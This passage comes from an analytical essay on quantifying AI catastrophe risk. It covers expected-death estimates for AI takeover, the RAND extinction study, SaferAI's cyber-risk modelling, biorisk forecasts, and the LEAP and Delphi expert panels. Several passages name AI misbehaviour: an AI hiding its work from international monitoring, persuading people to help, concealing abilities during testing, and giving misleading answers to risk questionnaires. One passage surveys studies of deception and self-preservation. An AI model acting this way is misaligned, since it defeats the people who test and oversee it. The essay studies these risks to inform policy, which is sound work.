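In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. In a world of 8 billion people, that gives

0.35 × 0.50 × 8 billion = 1.4 billion expected deaths.

The table repeats the calculation with a 5% chance of takeover and with higher death tolls.

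| Chance of takeover | Half of people die | 89% die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.4 billion | 2.49 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 5% | 200 million | 356 million | 400 million |

Raising the chance of takeover from 5% to 35% multiplies expected deaths by seven, while raising the share of people who die from 50% to 89% less than doubles them. Better evidence about the chance of takeover would therefore improve estimates of expected deaths more than better evidence about the share who die. Greenblatt thought that changing the estimated share from 25% to 90% should not usually change what people do, partly because survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of their future.

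However, the two factors do not always cover the same kinds of takeover. Carlsmith's 5% includes peaceful takeovers through trade, which Greenblatt excludes. Greenblatt's 50% would probably be too high for those cases, so 200 million could overstate the deaths that Carlsmith's view implies.

In the forum answer, ten years is the deadline for the takeover, and many of the deaths would come later. If all 1.4 billion deaths happened within ten years, they would average 140 million a year, more than twice the current total of roughly 60 million deaths a year from all causes. The product also leaves out deaths that AI causes without a takeover, such as those in a war that people start with AI weapons.

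The same inputs imply an 8.75% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25), though extinction could take up to 300 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that. The forum answer's extinction figure is roughly three times the AI portion of the Metaculus estimate, even though it covers only takeovers in the next ten years.

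### Could AI kill everyone at all?

These estimates assume that AI systems could kill everyone if they had enough power. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes how he and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether this was possible. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove their hypothesis by studying nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

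They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Replying to a reader who expected nuclear war to be the main route to a takeover, Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

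The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, but isolated communities would remain, and an AI would have to find and kill them separately. In the RAND report, which *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes at length, the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely but did not rule it out.

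The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the team considered this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would contribute. The team also noted that several methods combined could succeed even if a single method would fail.

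In all three scenarios, Vermeer writes, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

The team thought that people could plausibly create an AI with all four, even unintentionally. But they investigated only whether such an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They also doubted that probability forecasts, including those from the 2022 tournament, were much use to policymakers. Vermeer recommends steps such as reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance, which would make extinction less likely whether or not AI was the cause.

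The study provides even less evidence about smaller death tolls, because the team excluded every catastrophe that left a viable population. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would cause almost 8 billion deaths and still not count as extinction. All of RAND's findings are therefore compatible with Levin's estimate that a takeover would kill about 89% of people.

Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which seems to conflict with Greenblatt's estimate, where the largest category is people who die as a by-product of industrial growth. But the two analyses start at different points. RAND asked how an AI could overcome human resistance and monitoring with weapons, diseases or gases. Greenblatt's industrial growth happens after AI systems have already won, on a scale that could boil the oceans. RAND's result is therefore reassuring about accidents only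 while people are still in control.

The same distinction came up in the discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). One contributor argued that an AI that had permanently taken control could force some people to help it kill others, and could take as long as it needed to reach isolated communities. That would remove much of the difficulty that RAND found with pathogens, but the AI would still need a reason to pursue the last survivors.

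## Risk models that join test results to expert judgment

Estimates of the death toll in an AI takeover are based on argument, but modellers have more evidence about the harm people could do with AI. They have records of past cyberattacks and epidemics, and developers already test their systems for abilities relevant to both. Test scores don't measure harm directly, so the models that convert them into estimates of harm rely on expert judgment at the crucial step.

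### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a general method for making this conversion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. The modellers choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, types of attacker, target and method can combine in 560 ways, so the team picked a few combinations to represent the rest.
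2. They split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. They set a baseline, which is the value of each parameter when attackers use little or no AI.
4. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that resembles the work an attacker would have to do.
5. A small panel judges how far AI with a given score would change each parameter.
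6. A computer runs the model many times to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

In the fifth step, experts look at one benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve. They estimate, for instance, the probability that a criminal group with that system would complete one stage of an attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the modellers fill in the values between them. The panel follows the IDEA protocol, so the experts give a range with every answer. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

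An example with invented numbers shows how the parameters combine. Suppose 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The baseline is

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the panel thinks AI would raise these values to 150 groups, three attempts, 8% and $1.2 million, the total becomes $43.2 million. The harm more than quadruples, although no parameter grows by more than 60%. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the panel's value for every parameter is 20% too high, the total is about twice what it should be.

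The last step replaces these single values with ranges. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. After many runs, the modellers can state the probability that yearly damage exceeds, say, $1 billion. Drawing all of a run's values from one expert avoids the artificial mixtures in Bates's simulation.

### Where the evidence stops

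| Part of the model | What constrains it | What judgment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Records of past attacks | Which few scenarios represent the rest |
| Baseline | Past rates, incident reports, case studies | How to fill gaps in the records |
| AI ability | Benchmark scores | What a score implies about ability outside the test |
| Effect of AI on each parameter | Very little so far | Nearly everything |
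| Total harm | Arithmetic | How far the parameters rise and fall together |

The baseline is the most reliable part of the model. To test whether reviewers could catch mistakes in it, the SaferAI team falsified three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. Only one person was tested, but the result suggests that specialists know enough about ordinary cyberattacks to reject a bad estimate.

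Nobody could run the same check on the effect of AI, because no specialist knows the right answer. The best evidence would come from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, but these are expensive and each one covers only the AI systems used in it. The team chose benchmarks because they are cheap and apply to new systems, but this left experts to guess how a score translates into real attacks.

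The experts' ranges also leave out how much individual attacks vary around the average value of a parameter, because they describe only uncertainty about that average. Murray and colleagues expect this to understate the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. This is a serious gap for estimates of deaths, since a single extreme event could kill more people than all the others combined.

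### One human panel and eight simulated ones

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and measured the harm in dollars. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the others, the team prompted language models to answer as experts with various backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

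In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time raised the estimated harm above the baseline. The estimates were higher still for a system that could solve every benchmark task. No single parameter accounted for the increase across scenarios.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The model's estimates are therefore least certain for highly capable AI, where people most want them.

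The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human panel but predicted smaller increases in the quantities. They were also more confident than the panel, especially about highly capable AI. Their confidence deserves no more trust than the agreement Kauk found among language models about extinction risk. In an earlier test by the SaferAI team, simulated experts closely matched one of two groups of human experts, so it is unclear which people they should match.

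Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They instead offer comparisons, such as which stages of an attack become easiest with AI, and hope critics will dispute particular values.

### Epidemic risk before and after a test result

Researchers can also skip the steps in between and ask people directly how a test result would change the probability of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 8,000 times as high, at 800 million deaths.

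Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. The table shows the experts' median answers. Its last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, which gives a lower bound on expected deaths.

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
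| AI enables half of non-experts to do demanding virology work | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards include measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing safety rules, and a law requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. This estimate assumes that companies and governments adopt the safeguards, and doesn't account for how likely they are to do so.

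The experts' answers seem rough. Their median was slightly higher for a high score on a test (1.5%) than for large numbers of non-experts actually doing the work (1.25%), even though the test score should be less alarming. They may have reasoned that a system with such a score would have other dangerous abilities too, or they may not have distinguished finely between the two percentages.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the institute published the study. Participants who stood by their conditional forecast should then have raised their estimate of the risk to about 1.5%. A later survey by the institute casts doubt on whether people reason this way.

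### A laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports on a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025. The novices attempted three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

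| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. With numbers this small, the result is consistent with AI having doubled or halved the success rate. But it is strong evidence against the 27% that the forecasters expected. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the largest errors. A panel of subject experts may therefore be a poor judge of what AI adds, which SaferAI's fifth step requires it to estimate.

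The same forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. This equalled the earlier study's baseline rather than its conditional forecast of 1.5%, even though o3 had already matched the virologists and the event was defined slightly more broadly. The forecasters were a different panel, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that forecasts conditional on a test result can overstate how much people will change their estimates once the result arrives.

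Learning the trial's outcome also changed little. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower afterwards, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

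Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how high the risk would be if more novices in the trial succeeded with AI. If half succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%, about four times the estimate if only 5% did. The forecasters thought that laboratory skill mattered, but that a tenfold increase in the success rate would raise the risk much less than tenfold. Other things the trial could not measure, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak, must account for much of their disagreement.

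### From a test result to expected deaths

The epidemic study estimates only a probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also estimates a death toll, for one narrow danger, an epidemic that an individual or very small group starts deliberately. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, combined case studies, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey in a model with six parameters. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

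In the table, "with AI" means that AI has passed two stated tests of how much it helps people and that nobody has added safeguards in response.

| Estimate | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | 90% range for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Righetti, with AI | 1.0% | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 2,000 | 100 to 68,000 |
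| Reviewers, with AI | 0.6% | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |

The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers before giving theirs, so their agreement is weaker support for those numbers than it looks. The ranges are more informative than the central figures. The top of Righetti's range with AI is about 250 times the bottom.

The 14,000 is also the median of the simulated results. The mean must be higher because the largest results are so large. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as such products of uncertain numbers usually do, the mean is roughly 60,000. That would be the better figure for expected deaths, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean was the right average to use in Bates's simulation.

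### What 22 experts left unresolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed the weaknesses of such models. Malcolm Murray, the lead author of SaferAI's method, co-wrote the paper, so the doubts it lists are partly the modellers' own.

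The hardest problem is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against actual floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The participants found only partial substitutes, which a model can pass and still be wrong. Modellers can vary an input to see whether the answer depends on it, or check whether the most important parameters stay the same when different experts supply the numbers.

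A more convincing check is to compare one part of a model with an experiment, as the Active Site trial made possible. The SaferAI team hope to publish predictions before such trials begin. They also point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks and yearly records show no increase, somebody should review its assumptions. An increase in recorded damage would be harder to interpret, because attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at once. As more attackers adopt AI, it also becomes harder to tell what would have happened without it.

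The second problem is that parameters may depend on each other. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most models treat all the parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this hard to justify, since an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others.

Suppose an expert thinks a system with a given score is equally likely to be of little use to attackers or very useful to them. If it is of little use, there will be 10 attempts a year and 1% will succeed. If it is very useful, there will be 100 attempts a year and 10% will succeed. The average is 5.05 successful attacks a year. A model that samples the number of attempts and the success rate independently would instead average 55 attempts times 5.5%, or 3.03, which is 40% too low. SaferAI's method can produce this error because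 it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would probably try when success is more likely.

To address this, experts could estimate the links too, but they would have to supply dozens more numbers that they know even less about. According to the workshop paper, this can add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a reason to keep models small. However, small models give less information about where to intervene.

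Participants also worried about what the scenarios leave out. A model of nine attacks estimates the harm from those nine, so its total may be only a lower bound for all cyberattacks. Such an estimate is enough to decide which defence to strengthen first, but showing that a system falls below a legal limit on risk requires an upper bound.

Using AI to simulate experts raised a different concern, because the same kind of system that poses the danger would be estimating it. A capable model might give misleading answers if it recognised the purpose of the questions. The participants still wanted to test the approach because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology.

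The nearest thing to agreement was that several different models are better than one. Two models may give estimates of yearly damage that differ tenfold yet produce the same ranking of three safeguards, and a government choosing among the safeguards needs only the ranking. If the rankings differ, the modellers can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

### Modellers who decline to give a number

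All of these problems are worse for loss of control. SaferAI's method compares harm with and without AI, but loss of control cannot happen without AI, so there is no baseline. SaferAI believes the method could be adapted but has not yet published such a model.

Some researchers have concluded that they should not try to quantify some risks. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could lead to catastrophe as AI improves. For terrorism, they write expected harm as the product of attempts, success rate and severity, and then judge whether smaller conflicts would increase each one. For loss of control, they describe how war might push people to deploy unsafe systems early and give AI more authority, and how it might make failures harder to notice. They give no formula for these mechanisms, which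 they consider "too speculative to support even rough parameterization".

Even their terrorism estimates concern only the direction of change. When they call an increase in the success rate "highly likely", they mean that the rate will probably rise, by an unknown amount. They want to know whether smaller conflicts matter at least a tenth as much as wars between great powers, but judgments about direction cannot answer that. They acknowledge making no quantitative comparison, and conclude only that the subject deserves more research.

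*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) traces possible routes to extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Its equations link the probability of a catastrophe to the chance that humanity recovers, but the paper puts no values into them. It also gives no calibrated sensitivities, so readers cannot tell which assumption matters most. With Carlsmith's model, readers can work that out quickly, but only if they accept his numbers.

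Another alternative is to grade the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The reviewers rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean a low probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, and the reviewers note that realistic tests of the most dangerous traits might be irresponsible to run. The review also covered only systems available up to mid-2025. A grade like this accurately reflects the state of the research, but it is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger.

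### Explicit and hidden numbers

The main argument for giving a number anyway is that decisions imply one even if nobody writes it down. A regulator who spends the whole budget on defending against cyberattacks, because loss of control seems too speculative to model, has treated the probability of loss of control as close to zero. Touzet and colleagues argue that real trade-offs require estimates as well as scenarios, and that estimates alone cannot give a full picture of the risk.

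Written numbers are also easier to correct. Two people can both say that AI "significantly" increases a danger when one means by 10% and the other means tenfold. Once they give figures for each parameter, they can see where they disagree, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

However, people repeat estimates without their ranges. A newspaper can report 14,000 deaths a year and omit the modeller's range. Detailed models make the problem worse, because a long calculation looks like evidence even when every input is a guess. Kempkey and colleagues decline to parameterise loss of control for this reason.

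The case for explicit numbers is strong for cyberattacks and epidemics, where past events constrain the baseline and trials can expose a bad guess, as one did with the forecasters' 27%. An estimate for loss of control is mostly a statement of its author's beliefs. It is still useful for comparing beliefs and working out their implications, but splitting it into more parameters does not make it better founded. A modeller who cannot defend a single figure could at least give a range, even one spanning several orders of magnitude, so that readers can see which decisions the uncertainty affects.

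Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower probabilities that experiments can measure, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they then stop it. If tests put these at 90% and 80%, people would stop 72% of such incidents. These figures would apply only to the systems and conditions tested, and they would be too optimistic if an AI system hid the behaviour during testing. If the true chance of detection were 50%, people would stop only 40% of incidents. Murray and colleagues expect the same weakness in their own method, where a system that concealed its abilities would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

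## Two expert panels of 2026 with different death thresholds

Two expert panels whose results appeared in 2026 gave very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The median expert on one panel gave a 0.3% chance, while experts on the other gave an average of 21.5% for just one of 24 types of risk. Much of the gap comes from what each panel counted as a catastrophe. The first counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The second counted any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did other grave harm, such as ending democracy worldwide.

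### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Asking the same people repeatedly may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

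The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament used the same threshold, which is more than 800 million deaths in a population of 8 billion.

The experts answered under two assumptions about AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the forecasts they made with neither assumption.

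| Experts' median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

In its summary, the institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. One likely reason is that the assumptions describe AI only up to 2030. If progress is slow until then, people could still build far more capable systems by 2050 and face much of the same danger.

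The fivefold figure is also a ratio of two medians, which can differ from the change a typical expert expects. Suppose one expert gives 1% under slow progress and 2% under rapid progress, a second gives 2% and 30%, and a third gives 9% and 10%. The median rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the first expert's estimate only doubles, the second's rises fifteenfold and the third's barely changes.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

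These forecasts do not show that deliberately slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies, and the experts may have taken that into account.

### How likely is rapid progress?

Combining the two scenarios into one estimate requires knowing how likely each is. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results in 2025, seemed to provide these probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which left about half for a scenario in between.

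But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. She would then answer 20% for the rapid scenario, although her own probability of rapid progress is zero.

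The forecasts that don't assume a particular scenario avoid this problem, because each expert weighs the scenarios privately. Someone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than the panel did should move from the panel's median of 5% for 2100 towards 10%.

The experts also estimated the chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 10% with no assumption about AI progress and 15% assuming rapid progress. Subtracting the AI medians leaves about 5% for other causes either way. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but it suggests that the experts did not expect more capable AI to make the world much safer from other catastrophes.

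Some experts doubted that anyone could separate AI from the other causes. If two countries fight a nuclear war after an AI system gives a false warning, one expert may attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons, though the total risk would be the same for both.

The institute has also started asking four leading AI models about a similar event. In September 2026, their median probability was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' estimates. The models also forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later. When each assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose about 1.4-fold. This assumption is much milder than LEAP's rapid scenario. Like Kauk's 241 language models, these four do not count as independent opinions.

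### What the LEAP medians imply for deaths

Multiplying a probability by the death threshold gives a lower bound for expected deaths. For 2100, the medians give

slow progress: 2% × 800 million = 16 million

rapid progress: 10% × 800 million = 80 million.

With no assumption about progress, the bound is 40 million. These bounds are loose, because the 10% probability under rapid progress would mean 800 million expected deaths if every such catastrophe killed everyone.

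Using a median makes the bound even looser. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Their median is 2%, which gives the same 16 million as before. Their arithmetic mean is 10.5%, which gives 84 million. The two highest answers contribute almost all of the mean, but the median would still be 2% if both were 3%.

The mean could also be lower than the median. A median of 2% means only that about half of the panel gave 2% or more. If those experts all gave exactly 2% and the rest gave zero, the mean would be about 1% and the bound would fall to 8 million. So 16 million is a lower bound for an expert who gives the median answer, but the average across the panel could be higher or lower.

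The average is more likely to be above the median than below it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The LEAP experts often disagree too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's earlier questions. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

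### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

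The experts gave a 62% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people, 31 times the 2% they gave to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. A newspaper could accurately report that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not, but readers might imagine millions of deaths.

The event need not kill even 50. Its definition is compound, meaning that it joins different kinds of harm with "or". The probability of a compound event is

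P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

An event qualifies if it causes at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion in damage. An expert who answers 62% might think that any such event would kill at least 50 people, or she might be thinking only of cyberattacks that kill nobody. Her probability of at least 50 deaths could be anywhere from zero to 62%. Multiplying 62% by 50 gives 31 deaths, but her expected number of deaths could therefore be lower.

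### The Delphi study

A compound definition is a bigger problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers used the Delphi method, with anonymous feedback between rounds, to compare 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

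The experts came from 37 countries. Nearly half worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. To qualify, they needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, raters divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

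They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, so some experts may have imagined much stronger policies than others.

LEAP's scenarios specified how fast AI would progress but not what policies would be adopted. The forecasters had to predict those themselves, and they gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. The Delphi scenarios instead specified policy, so the experts had to judge AI progress. Because those scenarios assume that nobody adds any protection, the Delphi estimates should be higher, however catastrophe is defined.

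Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows the five with the highest severity ratings, along with AI misalignment, the study's term for AI systems that act against human goals or values.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
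| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether people misuse them or an AI system does harm on its own. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to develop AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

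The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate those experts are. The researchers acknowledge that their participants specialise in AI risk and have no tested record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Each participant also rated their own speciality, where they may see the most danger. The percentages are means, which a few very high answers can raise, unlike LEAP's medians.

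### A catastrophe that kills nobody

The experts worked from a table that defined each level of harm in ten areas. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, several countries without power, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible, so catastrophic harm in one area was enough for an outcome to count as a catastrophe.

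Under these rules, a disaster that killed 900,000 people would count only as "severe" unless it reached the top level in another area. A surveillance state would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

Suppose three experts rate the same risk. One sees a 20% chance of a pathogen that kills two million people, another a 20% chance of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion but kill nobody, and the third a 20% chance of permanent authoritarian rule without mass killing. All three assign 20% to "catastrophic", so the published average is 20%. Their average probability of more than a million deaths is 6.7%. If all three had been thinking of the pathogen, that probability would be 20%, and the published average would be the same.

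Many risks could probably reach the top level most easily through financial damage. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already do more damage than that in a year. One participant expected that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The same participant expected at least 100 deaths with mitigations, so on this view discrimination could reach the top level with far fewer than a million deaths.

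Other definitions of large-scale harm also set thresholds in deaths or money, but in very different proportions. *Extinction of the human species* cites a 2011 proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković to call any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI-model forecasts include harms of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, and the institute warns that these are "not forecasts of deaths alone". The Delphi researchers compare their results with a Metaculus forecasting question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

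| Definition | Deaths | Or damage of | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| AI-model forecasts | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last column divides the damage threshold by the death threshold. When the figure is low, an event can more easily meet the definition through financial damage before it does through deaths. The Delphi study has the lowest figure of the five. Its damage threshold is $100 billion, the same as for LEAP's smaller event, but its death threshold is 20,000 times as high.

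The Delphi results were within a factor of ten of the forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, and the researchers present this as some support for the results. But it is weak evidence that the experts were right about mass death, because the Metaculus question also counts financial losses.

The researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the ten areas may not match in severity. They think permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A single scale for every type of harm requires such comparisons, but it helps in ranking 24 very different risks. To get estimates of deaths as well, the researchers could have asked about each area of harm separately, but someone who rated every risk in both scenarios would then have had to give 480 sets of probabilities instead of 48.

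### Comparing 21.5% with 0.3%

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is compatible with any probability of more than a million deaths from zero to 21.5%. Even if every catastrophe the experts had in mind killed more than a million people, the lower bound on expected deaths would be

21.5% × 1 million = 215,000.

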